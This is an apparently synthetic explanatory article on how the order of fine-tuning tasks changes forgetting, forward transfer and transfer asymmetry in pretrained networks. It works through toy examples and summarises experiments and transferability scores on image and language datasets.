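# How the Order of Fine-Tuning Tasks Changes Forward Transfer and Forgetting in Pretrained Models

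## What it means for the order of fine-tuning to matter

A pretrained model is a neural network already trained on a large general dataset, such as millions of labelled photographs or a big share of the text on the web. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, specific dataset, such as pictures of crop diseases or school mathematics problems. Developers often fine-tune the same model more than once, training it on task A and then on task B without returning to A, perhaps because the data for A is private or no longer available. This order is written A→B. The reverse, B→A, uses the same starting model and the same two datasets, but it usually produces different weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does) and often different test scores.

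In practice, as *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) describes, a language model may go through instruction tuning on several families of tasks, then preference tuning on several kinds of feedback, then adaptation to its final use, and someone has to choose the order of the datasets. Three datasets can be ordered in six ways, and ten in more than three million.

Most models in this literature have two parts. The backbone is the stack of shared layers that turns an input into features, a list of numbers describing it. The head is the last layer, which turns features into a task's answers. In most methods for continual learning (the study of models that learn from data arriving over time), the head is a simple linear layer, according to *LibContinual* (2025). If every task has its own head, training on task B doesn't change task A's head, so any damage to A comes from changes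 to the backbone. With one shared head, the damage can come from changes to either part. The backbone is hard to score separately because it produces no answers. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) instead clusters the backbone's features after each task and checks how well the clusters match the true labels. This measure is rough, since it depends on the number of clusters and how the features are normalised.

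It also matters a great deal whether the model is told which task an input comes from. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes a task-incremental setting, where the model is given the task's identity and can use a separate head for each task, from a domain-incremental setting, where it must use one shared set of outputs for all tasks. Suppose handwritten digits are split into pairs, with 0 and 1 as the first task and 2 and 3 as the second. A task-incremental model is told that a digit comes from the second pair and only has to choose between 2 and 3. A domain-incremental model has to label a digit from any pair as even or odd.

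Forgetting differs so much between these settings that a forgetting figure means little unless the setting is given. In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) trained small networks on every ordered pair of five such digit tasks. Accuracy on the first task fell by an average of 1.3 points in the task-incremental runs and 35 points in the domain-incremental ones. On photographs, with features from a frozen pretrained network, the drops were 0.7 and 18.6 points.

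### Forgetting and forward transfer

Forgetting is the loss of performance on an earlier task A caused by training on a later task B. Training on B starts from the weights that suited A, and nothing in B's data keeps them there, so they move. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Hinton and others speculated in 1986 that the many small updates might mostly cancel in their effect on old tasks. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, instead found drastic losses in simple networks after only a little training on new data, and the phenomenon has been called "catastrophic" since.

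Researchers usually calculate forgetting from an accuracy matrix, whose entry (i, j) is accuracy on task j after training on task i of the sequence. For an A→B run, forgetting of A is accuracy on A just after training on A, minus accuracy on A after training on B. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?*, subtract in the opposite order, so more forgetting gives a more negative number. Kwapong uses the rise in test loss instead of accuracy.

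Forward transfer is the gain or harm on a later task B from having trained on an earlier task A, relative to a stated baseline. The result also depends on whether the model is tested on B before training on it, after a little training, or after all of it. Testing after full training is common, but Chen and colleagues object to this when the training method also constrains the model to protect old tasks, because the constraint lowers the score on B and makes transfer look poor. They instead freeze the backbone after training on A, fit a temporary linear head on a few examples per class from B, and record that head's test accuracy. When tasks have separate heads, it is hard to measure transfer before training on B without a step like this, because B's own head is still untrained.

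### Order effect and transfer asymmetry

People who say that order matters can mean either of two things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

One is the order effect: the difference between the finished A→B model and the finished B→A model on the same test set. Sweeney writes it as

Δ_E(A, B) = L_E(θ_AB) − L_E(θ_BA),

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the two sets of final weights and L_E is the loss on a test dataset E. A negative value means that A→B did better on E. The test dataset can be A, or B, or a third one that neither run trained on.

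The other is transfer asymmetry, where A helps B by a different amount than B helps A. The gain for B is the difference between its score with and without training on A beforehand, and the gain for A is the difference between its score with and without training on B beforehand. Transfer asymmetry compares these two gains, which are measured on different tests, rather than two finished models.

The order of fine-tuning tasks matters because earlier tasks change the model that later tasks start from. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a formula in which the outcome depends on the setting and the learner's current state, which in turn depends on its starting state and everything it has trained on since. On this account, two studies that use the same tasks in different orders are testing two different learners. A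 pretrained model's starting state is the result of its earlier training, and for most released models the experimenter cannot inspect the data used in that training.

*Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (Li and Hiratani, 2025) gives a small example. A network learned to classify images as cat or ship, then frog or truck, then horse or deer. Learning the tasks in reverse order gave higher average accuracy at the end, over ten random seeds.

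Two runs with the same task order end at different scores because their initial weights and data shuffling differ, so an order effect is meaningful only if it is larger than this variation. Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, tested this with artificial striped images. Swapping the last two of three tasks changed average forgetting by 0.11 and average accuracy by 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate experiment with six tasks, changing only the seed moved average forgetting by about 0.005 and average accuracy by about 0.05. Reordering changed both measures significantly more than the seed did, but accuracy was the noisier of the two.

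Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, ran all 24 orders of four driving tasks, in which a network predicts where nearby road users will go. With four learning algorithms and three repeats, this came to 288 runs. Order accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in both the error on the task just learned and the later change in error on old tasks. Between 90% and 99% of this order effect came from which task was first, because the smallest dataset was too small for a network to learn from scratch. After the first stage, order mattered about as much as rerunning the training did. These networks were not pretrained, and a pretrained model does not start from scratch, so the 65% to 91% figures are probably a poor guide to how much order matters in fine-tuning.

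An experiment can run both orders without reporting an order effect. *Not All Parameters Are Created Equal* (2025) describes language models that trained for five epochs (full passes through the data) on mathematics problems and then five on general instructions, or the reverse. Under ordinary fine-tuning, performance on whichever task came first fell by more than 16 to 24 points. These figures measure forgetting on two different tasks, so they don't give the order effect, which requires comparing the two final models on the same test.

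Transfer can be asymmetric even when training has no task order. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, fine-tuned language models on mixtures of question types drawn from one collection of neuroscience papers. Each run used 6,000 shuffled examples and excluded the question type being tested. In a 32-billion-parameter model, including definitions in the mixture instead of an average question type raised accuracy on multi-hop questions (which require combining several facts) by 5.27 points. Including multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.24 points. The effects in the two directions differed reliably in 14 of the 28 pairs of question types, but had reliably opposite signs in only three. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents trained on two control tasks at once, where one task could help the other while being harmed by it.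 The paper calls this measurement a proxy for the sequential case, which seems right, because simultaneous training can show that a pair is asymmetric but not which order leaves the better model.

### Two tasks worked by hand

A model with two weights can show all of these quantities. Its prediction for an input x is the dot product w·x, where w = (w₁, w₂) starts at (0, 0). Task A requires a·w = 1 for the input a = (1, 0), and task B requires b·w = 2 for the input b = (0.5, 0.866). The error on a task is the squared difference between the prediction and the target. Both inputs have length one and the angle between them is 60 degrees, so their overlap a·b is 0.5. Later sections reuse these two tasks, once starting from nonzero weights.

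The training rule comes from Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*. Each task sets one condition on two weights, so infinitely many weight settings fit it. Gradient descent, run to convergence, finds the one nearest to where it started. For an input x of length one this gives

w_new = w + (target − x·w) x.

The model measures how far its prediction falls short and moves along x by that amount.

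In the order A→B, the weights start at zero, so the shortfall on A is 1 and training on A changes the weights to (1, 0). The prediction for B is now 0.5, which leaves a shortfall of 1.5, and adding 1.5 times b to the weights gives (1.75, 1.30), which solves B. But the prediction for A has risen from 1 to 1.75, so its squared error has gone from 0 to 0.75² = 0.5625.

In the order B→A, the shortfall on B is 2, so training on B moves the weights to 2b = (1, 1.73). The prediction for A then already equals its target of 1, so training on A doesn't change the weights and the model forgets nothing.

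| Stage | Weights | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 1 | 4 |
| After A only | (1, 0) | 0 | 2.25 |
| After A→B | (1.75, 1.30) | 0.5625 | 0 |
| After B only | (1, 1.73) | 0 | 0 |
| After B→A | (1, 1.73) | 0 | 0 |

The two orders differ in the shortfall, which is how far the prediction for the second task is from its target when training on that task begins. Training on the second task shifts the prediction for the first by the overlap between the inputs times this shortfall. The overlap is 0.5 in both orders, but the shortfall is 1.5 for A→B and 0 for B→A, so the shifts are 0.75 and 0. The second shift is exactly zero only because of the chosen targets. If A's target were 1.2, B→A would leave a squared error of 0.01 on B, still far below the 0.49 that A→B would leave on A.

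The order effect on test A is 0.5625 − 0 = 0.5625, the same as the forgetting of A. On test B it is zero, because both models solve B. The two match on A because the B→A model has just finished training on A, so its error there equals the error the A→B model had before it trained on B. Kwapong found nearly the same match in real networks. Across several image datasets, forgetting of A and the order effect on A ranked the runs almost identically (rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00), and their average sizes were within 20% of each other. Kwapong notes that this result is close to true by construction. The match is weaker when the network learns A badly.

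The table also shows forward transfer. Before any training on B, the error on B is 4 from zero weights and 2.25 after training on A. The error on A is 1 from zero weights and 0 after training on B. Each task helps the other, but which helps more depends on the scale. In raw error, A helps more, reducing the error on B by 1.75, while B reduces the error on A by 1. As a share of the starting error, B helps more, removing all of the error on A, while A removes 44% of the error on B. Once training on the second task is complete, its error is zero with or without the first, so the final error doesn't reveal any transfer.

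The two questions can have different answers if the tasks change slightly. Suppose both targets are 1. Training on either task now cuts the error on the other from 1 to 0.25, so transfer is symmetric on any scale. The final models still differ. A→B ends at (1.25, 0.43) with an error of 0.0625 on A and none on B, while B→A ends at (1, 0.87) with those errors swapped. A study that averaged the errors on the two tests would find no order effect, but a study that used only one of the tests would find an effect.

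With the original targets restored, we can replace B with a larger task C, which requires both a·w = 1 and b·w = 2 and whose error is the sum of the two errors. Training on A first cuts the error on C from 5 to 2.25, and training on C first cuts the error on A from 1 to 0, so transfer is unequal in the two directions on either scale. But only one pair of weights satisfies C, and it also satisfies A, so A→C and C→A both end at (1, 1.73) and order has no effect on any test.

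## How asymmetric transfer between image datasets is measured

Fine-tuning on two image datasets, A and B, in both orders produces four models besides the pretrained one: A alone, B alone, A→B and B→A. Testing all five models on both datasets gives ten accuracies. The table below combines the accuracy matrices of the two runs, which share a row for the pretrained model. The numbers are invented.

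| Model | Accuracy on A (%) | Accuracy on B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 40 | 60 |
| A alone | 80 | 52 |
| A→B | 71 | 97 |
| B alone | 46 | 95 |
| B→A | 84 | 90 |

Write acc_A(A→B) for the accuracy of the A→B model on A, and so on. Then

forgetting of A = acc_A(A) − acc_A(A→B) = 80 − 71 = 9

forgetting of B = acc_B(B) − acc_B(B→A) = 95 − 90 = 5

forward transfer to B = acc_B(A→B) − acc_B(B) = 97 − 95 = 2

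forward transfer to A = acc_A(B→A) − acc_A(A) = 84 − 80 = 4.

The baselines cost nothing extra, because the model trained on B alone is just the halfway point of the B→A run.

Backward transfer is the change in accuracy on an earlier task after later training, so here it is forgetting with the sign reversed (−9 and −5). For longer sequences, *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017), an early source for these metrics, averages the change over all earlier tasks. Backward transfer can be positive if later training improves accuracy on an earlier task. Li and colleagues measure error instead of accuracy, so a positive number in their driving study means that performance got worse.

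The order effect on a dataset is what the model forgets when that dataset comes first plus what it gains from forward transfer when that dataset comes second. On test A, the A→B model trails B→A by 13 points, the sum of the 9 points of forgetting and 4 points of forward transfer reported above. On test B, it leads by 7 points, from 5 points of forgetting and 2 of forward transfer. When forward transfer is small, the order effect nearly equals forgetting, as it did in Kwapong's runs. Averaged over both tests, B→A scores 87 and A→B scores 84.

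### Four versions of forward transfer

The formula above compares models after full training on the second dataset. Three other versions are common, and the four can give different results for the same pair of datasets, as in this invented example.

| Version | Effect of A on B | Effect of B on A |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy | 52 − 60 = −8 | 46 − 40 = +6 |
| Linear probe on frozen features | 78 − 75 = +3 | 60 − 62 = −2 |
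| Accuracy after full fine-tuning | 97 − 95 = +2 | 84 − 80 = +4 |
| Steps to reach a set accuracy | 300 instead of 500 | 800 instead of 800 |

By zero-shot accuracy, training on dataset A first harms performance on dataset B, while training on B first helps performance on A. With a linear probe, A helps B and B harms A. After full fine-tuning, each dataset helps the other. By learning speed, A helps B, but B does not help A.

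The zero-shot change is a model's accuracy on B after fine-tuning on A but before any training on B, minus the pretrained model's accuracy on B. Measuring it requires a model that can already attempt B. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, does this by comparing an image's features with the features of a phrase naming each class and picking the closest. In *TASSO*, Sun, Barbato and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the image side of CLIP on eight datasets in turn. Under plain fine-tuning, the worst drop on datasets the model had not yet trained on averaged 21 points. Such a drop can mean that the image features have drifted away from the fixed text features, even if they still separate the classes of B well. Some ordering rules average the zero-shot changes in the two directions, which would give −1 in the table and hide the asymmetry.

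Chen and colleagues use a linear probe, which avoids the drift by training a new head on the frozen backbone. They found that training methods that forget less also tend to score higher on this probe, with most rank correlations above 0.5. Among methods that started from a pretrained model, the exception was one that fits the head first and then fine-tunes the whole network. This comparison is between training methods, so it doesn't establish that pairs of datasets with less forgetting have more transfer.

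Full fine-tuning adapts the backbone, so it can erase a difference that the probe detects. Learning speed can show a difference that has vanished by the end of training. To measure learning speed, *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* suggests adding rows to the accuracy matrix by testing more often, up to once per training example. An experimenter can then compare how many steps each run takes to reach a chosen accuracy, or measure the area between two learning curves.

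The full fine-tuning version is more relevant if the model will be trained on B to completion. The probe is better for studying how the backbone changed.

### Points gained or errors removed

Even with the version fixed, the answer can depend on the scale, as it did in the two-weight model. In the invented example, training on B first raises accuracy on A from 80 to 84%, and training on A first raises accuracy on B from 95 to 97%. B therefore helps A more in percentage points. But A helps B more in relative error reduction, because the error on B falls by 40%, from 5 to 3%, while the error on A falls by 20%, from 20 to 16%.

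Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Task2Vec*, use the relative scale:

D_ft(a→b) = (E[ℓ_a→b] − E[ℓ_b]) / E[ℓ_b],

where ℓ_b is the test error after training on b from a fixed starting point, ℓ_a→b is the error after training on a first, and E averages over repeated training runs. Negative values are gains, so the example gives −0.40 for A→B and −0.20 for B→A.

Neither scale is the correct one. Percentage points give the number of extra test images the model gets right per 100. The share of errors removed makes an easy dataset comparable with a hard one, but it is unstable near zero error. For example, one more mistake per 100 images would halve the 40% cut on B to 20%. Publishing the raw accuracies lets readers compute either measure. If A helps B but B hurts A, the asymmetry appears on both scales, because neither changes the sign of an effect.

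### Directed measures, from 2018 to 2025

Fine-tuning in both orders for every pair of datasets takes a lot of compute (20 datasets make 190 pairs), so researchers have looked for less demanding ways to score how well a source dataset prepares a model for a target. The measures from 2018 to 2020 are outdated, but later ones build on them.

In *Taskonomy*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) trained a network for each of 26 vision tasks, such as depth estimation, edge detection and scene classification, on about 4 million images of indoor scenes. Every image had labels for every task, so differences between the images could not cause differences in transfer. To measure transfer from one task to another, they froze the source network's backbone and trained a small readout network on its features, with 8 to 120 times less data than the original networks. This method is close to a linear probe,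 and it can't measure forgetting because the backbone never changes.

The losses of these readouts have different units, so an error in depth can't be compared with an error in scene labels. Rescaling each target's losses to run from 0 to 1 doesn't help much, because the same fall in loss can be a large improvement in output on one task and a small one on another. Zamir and colleagues therefore kept only rankings. For each target task, they compared every pair of sources and recorded the share of images on which each did better. They divided each source's share by the other's, and used the principal eigenvector of the resulting matrix, scaled to sum to 1, as the sources' scores. With two sources, if one does better on 80% of the images, the ratio is 4 to 1 and the scores are 0.8 and 0.2.

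A source that wins 80% of the images scores 0.8 whether it wins them narrowly or by a wide margin, and the scores change when other sources enter the tournament. The score for A→B ranks A among the sources for B, while the score for B→A ranks B among the sources for A, so the difference between them is weak evidence about the size of any transfer asymmetry. *Task2Box* (2024) represents datasets as boxes that can contain one another, and interprets an affinity of 1 in this matrix to mean that the source contains the target, a stronger conclusion than rankings can support.

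Zamir and colleagues found asymmetries. Transfer from surface normals (the direction each surface faces) to depth worked better than transfer from depth to normals, even though normals are a derivative of depth. Transferring through an intermediate task performed the same as transferring directly from source to target in almost all cases.

Achille and colleagues replaced the transfer runs with one vector per dataset. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet (a large set of labelled photographs), fitted a new head for each dataset, and computed how sensitive the predictions were to small changes in each filter of the backbone. The distance between two such vectors, d_sym, is symmetric. To get a direction, they subtract a bonus for complex sources:

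d_asym(a→b) = d_sym(a, b) − α d_sym(a, t₀),

where t₀ is the vector of a trivial task and α is 0.15. Lower values predict better transfer. Subtracting one direction from the other cancels the shared term and leaves

d_asym(a→b) − d_asym(b→a) = α [d_sym(b, t₀) − d_sym(a, t₀)].

So the formula always rates the more complex dataset in a pair as the better source. Because it assumes that richer sources transfer better, it can't be used to test that assumption. It was still useful for choosing a source. On 50 species-classification tasks, the backbones it picked had errors 10% above those of the best available choice, compared with 43% for the symmetric distance and 30% for always using the plain ImageNet backbone. But this experiment compared sources for a fixed target, not transfer in both directions between a pair of datasets.

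Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, need only one pass of the target images through a finished source model. For each target image x_i, the source model gives probabilities θ(x_i)_z over its own classes z, even if none of them fits the image. Counting how these probabilities line up with the target labels gives an estimate P̂(y|z) of how often label y goes with source class z. The score is the average log probability that this two-step prediction assigns to the true labels:

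LEEP = (1/n) Σ_i log Σ_z P̂(y_i|z) θ(x_i)_z.

Scores closer to zero are better. The score takes little compute, and under a mild condition it is a lower bound on the log-likelihood that the best retrained head, one form of linear probe, would reach on the same data.

The score tends to fall as the target gets more classes. If the source model's outputs carried no information about the labels, the score for K equally common classes would be −ln K, or −0.69 for two classes and −4.61 for 100. A difference between the score from A to B and the score from B to A can therefore simply reflect a difference in the number of classes. Nguyen and colleagues validated the score against real accuracy on 200 subsets of one dataset, with between 2 and 100 classes each. Accuracy also tends to fall as classes are added, so some of the agreement may come from class count alone.

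Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence Transferability and Task Order Selection in Continual Learning*, extended such scores to whole sequences. Let tr(m, D) be any transfer score for model m on dataset D, and m_t the model after stage t of T. Then

total forward transferability = 1/(T−1) × Σ_{t=2..T} tr(m_{t−1}, D_t)

total reverse transferability = 1/(T−1) × Σ_{t=1..T−1} tr(m_T, D_t).

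When a model is trained on A and then B, the forward total is the score on B after training only on A, and the second total is the score on A after training on both. One study computed these totals for 20 random task orders in each of three image benchmarks, using a score based on how well a model's features explain the labels. Both totals tended to rise with final average accuracy, with correlations from 0.36 to 0.98 depending on the training method and benchmark. On the benchmark with the most classes, 9 of the 16 correlations for the forward total were not statistically significant.

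These totals can only be computed after running the sequence, so they can't be used to choose an order in advance. To do that, the 2025 paper trains a small model on each dataset, scores it on the others, and repeatedly picks the dataset that transfers worst to those remaining, on the theory that hard datasets should come first. This method beat random orders on 20 tasks made from one dataset of 100 object classes. But with only two datasets, it always picks the order with the lower forward score, the opposite of what is intended, so it is unsuitable for choosing between A→B and B→A.

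### Other reasons the two directions can differ

Dataset size is the most obvious confound. In the driving study by Li and colleagues, the smallest dataset, of cars merging in a city, had 5,378 records, while the others had between 50,905 and 134,269. Networks trained first on city merges missed the true endpoint of a car's path by 21.5 metres on average, while networks trained first on another dataset missed by 1.0 to 2.8 metres on that dataset. When city merges came last, the error on them was 1.2 metres. Pairwise transfer computed from these runs would make every other dataset look like an excellent source for city merges. Size may be the whole explanation, but this dataset also had the most unusual speeds, and the experiment can't separate the two. Cutting both datasets in a pair to the same size removes the confound, but it also changes the datasets under study.

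If both datasets are trained on for the same number of epochs, the larger one gets more steps and moves the weights further, while an equal number of steps gives the smaller one more passes through the same images. Sun and colleagues trained on each dataset for 1,000 steps or ten epochs, whichever ended sooner, so the smallest datasets could get fewer than 1,000 steps. The A→B model also trains for longer in total than the baseline B model, so a gain on B might come from the extra steps and not from A. Fine-tuning the B model for the same total number of steps is a simple way to check this.

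Ceiling effects limit the gains on easy datasets, since a model at 95% can improve by at most 5 points. A very poor start inflates them. When the driving networks started with city merges, their error on earlier datasets fell by an average of 12.2 metres as training went on, but most of this apparent backward transfer was recovery from a bad first stage. The later errors averaged 1.5 metres, and the starting errors they were compared with averaged 13.7. With four datasets, the first one also has 11/18 of the weight in the average change, because every later stage includes a comparison with it.

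A new head usually starts from random weights, and its early gradients can disturb good features in the backbone while the head is still untrained. If the two task orders start with different random heads, some of the difference between their results comes from the heads. Using the same initial head weights in both runs helps, as does training the head before unfreezing the backbone. The CLIP experiments avoid the problem because fixed text features serve as the head.

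Many optimizers, such as Adam, keep running averages of recent gradients. If these averages carry over from dataset A to dataset B, the first steps on B partly follow the gradients of A. Resetting them between datasets in both orders avoids this. Li and colleagues treat the optimizer's state as part of the learner, alongside the weights. This seems right, because two runs with identical weights can still take different next steps.

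### Repeated runs and rotated sequences

Li and colleagues split the variation in a result Z into two parts:

Var(Z) = E[Var(Z | order)] + Var(E[Z | order]).

The first term is the variation between reruns of the same order, and the second is the variation between the averages of different orders. Repeating one order any number of times estimates only the first term. Running many orders once each mixes both terms together.

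Their three replicates of each combination varied a lot. Among the 72 runs that started with city merges, the error after the first stage ranged from 4.7 to 42.9 metres, though the training data in that stage were the same. For two orders that differed only in their last two datasets, the four training algorithms had exactly opposite rankings by error on the dataset just learned. In both, the best algorithm beat the runner-up by less than 0.63 standard deviations of the replicates, so the reversal is probably noise. When they left out the six orders that started with city merges, the order explained 19% to 40% of the variation, down from 65% to 91%. Differences between reruns of the same order then explained more of the variation than the order did on three of the four measures. Three replicates give only a rough standard deviation, so these shares are approximate too.

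Eight datasets can be ordered in 40,320 ways, too many to run, so Sun and colleagues rotate one sequence, moving the first dataset to the end each time, until each dataset has started once. Under plain fine-tuning, final average accuracy ranged from 68.7% to 78.0%, and average forgetting ranged from 8.8 to 19.2 points. The best and worst sequences differ only in the position of the satellite images, which come first in the best and last in the worst. The results for each sequence are reported without a spread over reruns, so some of the gap may be chance. But six of the seven other methods in the benchmark also did worse with satellite images last, which suggests a real effect. With the method that Sun and colleagues propose, which limits forgetting, accuracy varied by only 0.4 points across the eight rotations.

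Rotation shows how much a dataset's position matters, but it hardly tests the order of adjacent pairs. In this benchmark, aircraft come directly before textures in seven of the eight sequences, and textures never come directly before aircraft. Measuring the order effect for that pair would require swapping them.

### Testing symmetry itself

Two gains can each be clearly above zero without being clearly different from each other. Suppose both test sets in the invented example have 1,000 images. Random sampling of test images then gives the 4-point gain on A a standard error of about 1.7 points and the 2-point gain on B a standard error of about 0.9 points. Each gain is about 2.3 standard errors above zero, but the difference between them is 2 points with a standard error of 1.9, so it's unclear which gain is larger. These estimates treat the models' mistakes as independent. Testing the models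 on the same images usually reduces the standard errors, while variation between training runs increases them.

Siboni and Rostami ran a proper test of this kind, on language models. They trained on 94 distinct mixtures of eight question types and fitted, for each target type T,

accuracy on T = μ_T + Σ_S β_S→T z_S + noise,

where z_S is 1 if type S is in the mixture and 0 otherwise. They then expressed each β relative to the average source for that target. For each of the 28 pairs of types, they tested whether β_S→T equals β_T→S by resampling the mixtures with replacement, refitting, and forming a 95% bootstrap interval for the difference.

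In the 32-billion-parameter model, 14 of the 28 intervals excluded zero, compared with about 1.4 expected by chance if transfer were always symmetric. Thirteen excluded zero in a model from a different family, and 9 did when the texts were cancer abstracts instead of neuroscience papers. The largest asymmetry was between multi-hop questions and causal explanations. Relative to an average source, including multi-hop questions raised accuracy on causal explanations by 10.7 points, while including causal explanations raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 2.6 points.

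These differences are in points, so they have the same scale problem. One question type, matching terms to definitions, was so easy that its accuracy barely changed with the training mixture. Transfer can therefore look asymmetric when this type is paired with any type whose accuracy does change, and 3 of the 14 pairs include it. The pairs with opposite signs don't have this problem, although a negative sign here means the source was worse than the average source, which doesn't always mean it was harmful.

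The regression assumes that a mixture's examples are shuffled together, so it doesn't model sequences. Siboni and Rostami checked whether it could predict order effects anyway. They trained on two question types in consecutive blocks, in both orders with three seeds each, and tested on a third type. They predicted that accuracy would be higher with the more helpful type last, by half the difference between the two types' effects. The prediction held for definitions and critiques of research methods, tested on multi-hop questions. Putting definitions last gained 9.6 points in a 4-billion-parameter model, against a predicted 8.3, and the gain was similar at two other model sizes. Of the four other pairs with recorded predictions, three showed no clear effect and one went in the opposite direction by 5.5 points.

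The standard learning-rate schedule shrinks the updates towards the end of training, which weakens the influence of whatever comes last. With a constant learning rate, the gain from putting definitions last grew from 9.6 to 15.1 points.

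## Experiments that swap two image datasets

A simple way to look for transfer asymmetry between two image datasets is to train a network on each and then move each network to the other dataset. Fayek, Cavedon and Wu (2018) did this in *On the Transferability of Representations in Neural Networks Between Datasets and Tasks* with three datasets of small colour photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 show animals, vehicles and other objects in 10 and 100 classes respectively. SVHN shows house numbers, labelled by digit.

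A 40-layer DenseNet, a network in which each layer within a block feeds all the later ones in that block, was trained on each dataset. All of its layers except the output layer were then copied into a new network for another dataset. Some of the copied layers were frozen, starting from the first block, and the rest of the network was trained on the new dataset. This was repeated with different numbers of blocks frozen, from none up to everything except the output layer. If the frozen layers compute features that the new dataset needs, accuracy stays close to that of a network trained only on that dataset, and otherwise it drops.

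Layers from the two CIFAR networks transferred with a smaller drop in accuracy than layers from the SVHN network. Fayek and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR's classes being more general than SVHN's ten digits. They published the accuracies only as a graph, so the size of the gap is hard to state. The two CIFAR datasets also contain the same kind of photographs, so each is a natural source for the other regardless of how varied its classes are. Comparing CIFAR→SVHN with SVHN→CIFAR is more informative, but digits are easier to classify than 100 kinds of object, and an easy task may lose little accuracy even with unsuitable features.

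### Handwritten letters and a synthetic version

Gerace, Saglietti and colleagues (2022), in *Probing transfer learning with a model of synthetic correlated datasets*, built a pair of datasets that differ mainly in variety. The hard dataset covers all the letters in EMNIST, a collection of images of handwritten characters, and the easy one covers only some of them. In both, the network classifies each letter as belonging to an even or an odd class, so the number of possible answers is the same. Both directions of transfer used 24,000 source images.

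The researchers trained a two-layer network, with 500 units in the first layer, on the source dataset, then froze the first layer and refitted the last layer on the target. They compared it with a network whose first layer was random and frozen, and with a network trained on the target from scratch. With few target images, transfer from hard to easy beat these baselines by about 10 points, and transfer from easy to hard by about 5. The gap would be wider if measured as the share of errors removed, because the easy target has a lower baseline error.

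To find out what causes the gap, they wrote down a recipe for artificial datasets:

x = ReLU(cF / √L), y = sign(c·θ / √L).

F holds L fixed patterns, each the size of an image. To make a new image, the recipe draws L random coefficients c, adds up the patterns weighted by c, and sets negative pixels to zero (the ReLU function). The label y depends on the same coefficients, weighted by a fixed vector θ. L is therefore the dataset's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent factors behind its variation. Real image datasets have far fewer such factors than pixels. Gerace and colleagues cite estimates of about 15 for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and about 35 for CIFAR-10.

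The easy artificial dataset had 100 patterns and the hard one had 400, including versions of the same 100. Transfer from hard to easy gained more than 10 points, and transfer from easy to hard gained about 5, much as with the letters. The datasets also differed slightly in ways other than intrinsic dimension, since the shared patterns had a correlation of 0.8 between the two datasets and the label weights had a correlation of 0.9. This mismatch is the same in both directions, so it can't produce an asymmetry by itself.

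Another set of calculations removed the mismatch and varied the source and target dimensions while keeping their sum at 500. A 400-pattern source and a 100-pattern target share 100 patterns, and reversing the sizes leaves that number unchanged. Those patterns make up all of the 100-pattern target but only a quarter of the 400-pattern one. The gain over random features was much larger when the target was the simpler dataset, especially with few target examples.

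These results come from a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, which gives the test error of the refitted last layer. Simulations agreed closely with it, and a simulated version with four classes instead of two showed the same pattern. The model has only two layers and relies on Gaussian assumptions, so its match with the letter experiments is encouraging but is weak evidence about the size of the effect in a modern network.

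### The richer-source explanation

These experiments suggest that training first on the dataset that covers more features helps a network learn the narrower one more than the reverse order helps it learn the broader one. A network trained on the broader dataset already computes most of the features useful for the narrower one, but training only on the narrower dataset leaves it without some features it needs for the broader one.

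The two-weight model from the first section behaves this way. Task C contains task A, and training on C first removes a larger share of the error on A than training on A first removes of the error on C.

Overlap between two tasks isn't enough to produce this. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, analysed linear networks in which each task depends on a single direction in the input. The network trains on unlimited source data, and then only its last layer trains on the target. Their formula for the target error simplifies to

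error = (1 − ν) × (1 − α² [1 − 1/(1 + χν)²]),

where ν (below 1) is the number of target examples per input dimension, α is the alignment between the two directions, and χ is how strongly source training reshaped the features. Without pretraining the error is 1 − ν, so any alignment helps. But α is the same in both directions. If ν and χ are too, swapping source and target changes nothing. For transfer to be asymmetric, the tasks have to differ in something besides their overlap, such as how many features each one needs or how much data each one has.

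How rich a source dataset is depends on its labels as well as its images. Gerace and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits labelled by the brightness of the image, then transferred it to telling even digits from odd ones. Although the images were the same, the transferred features did no better than random ones. *Features are fate* (2024) reaches the same conclusion from theory. A network's ability to transfer depends on the features it learned on the source task, and a network that learned only the features that task required may be unable to transfer to tasks that need others. Networks whose features had changed by an intermediate amount during source training transferred more flexibly.

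A harder source dataset can also be a poor match for the target. In *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2019) pretrained the same small network on either MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images designed as a harder replacement for MNIST. The two datasets had the same number of images and classes. On 600 house-number images, the MNIST features clearly improved on training from scratch, but the Fashion-MNIST features barely did.

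The strongest counterexample is theoretical. On tasks where the answer is a polynomial of the input, Lauditi and colleagues found that transfer from an easier task to a harder one helped, but transfer from the harder to the easier did not. One possible reason is that a network may never learn a hard source properly, and so has no richer features to pass on. This fits their finding that when source data was limited, training that strongly reshaped the features could make transfer harmful. In the synthetic datasets, too, a network trained on too few source examples produced features no better than random. So the explanation should apply only when the network learns the source well.

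### Is it just dataset size?

Dataset size can't explain the results of the first two experiments, though its effect could be mistaken for that of richness because broad datasets tend to be large. SVHN was a worse source than the CIFAR datasets even though it had 598,388 training images, about 13 times the 45,000 in each of them. In the letters experiment, the sources were equal in size.

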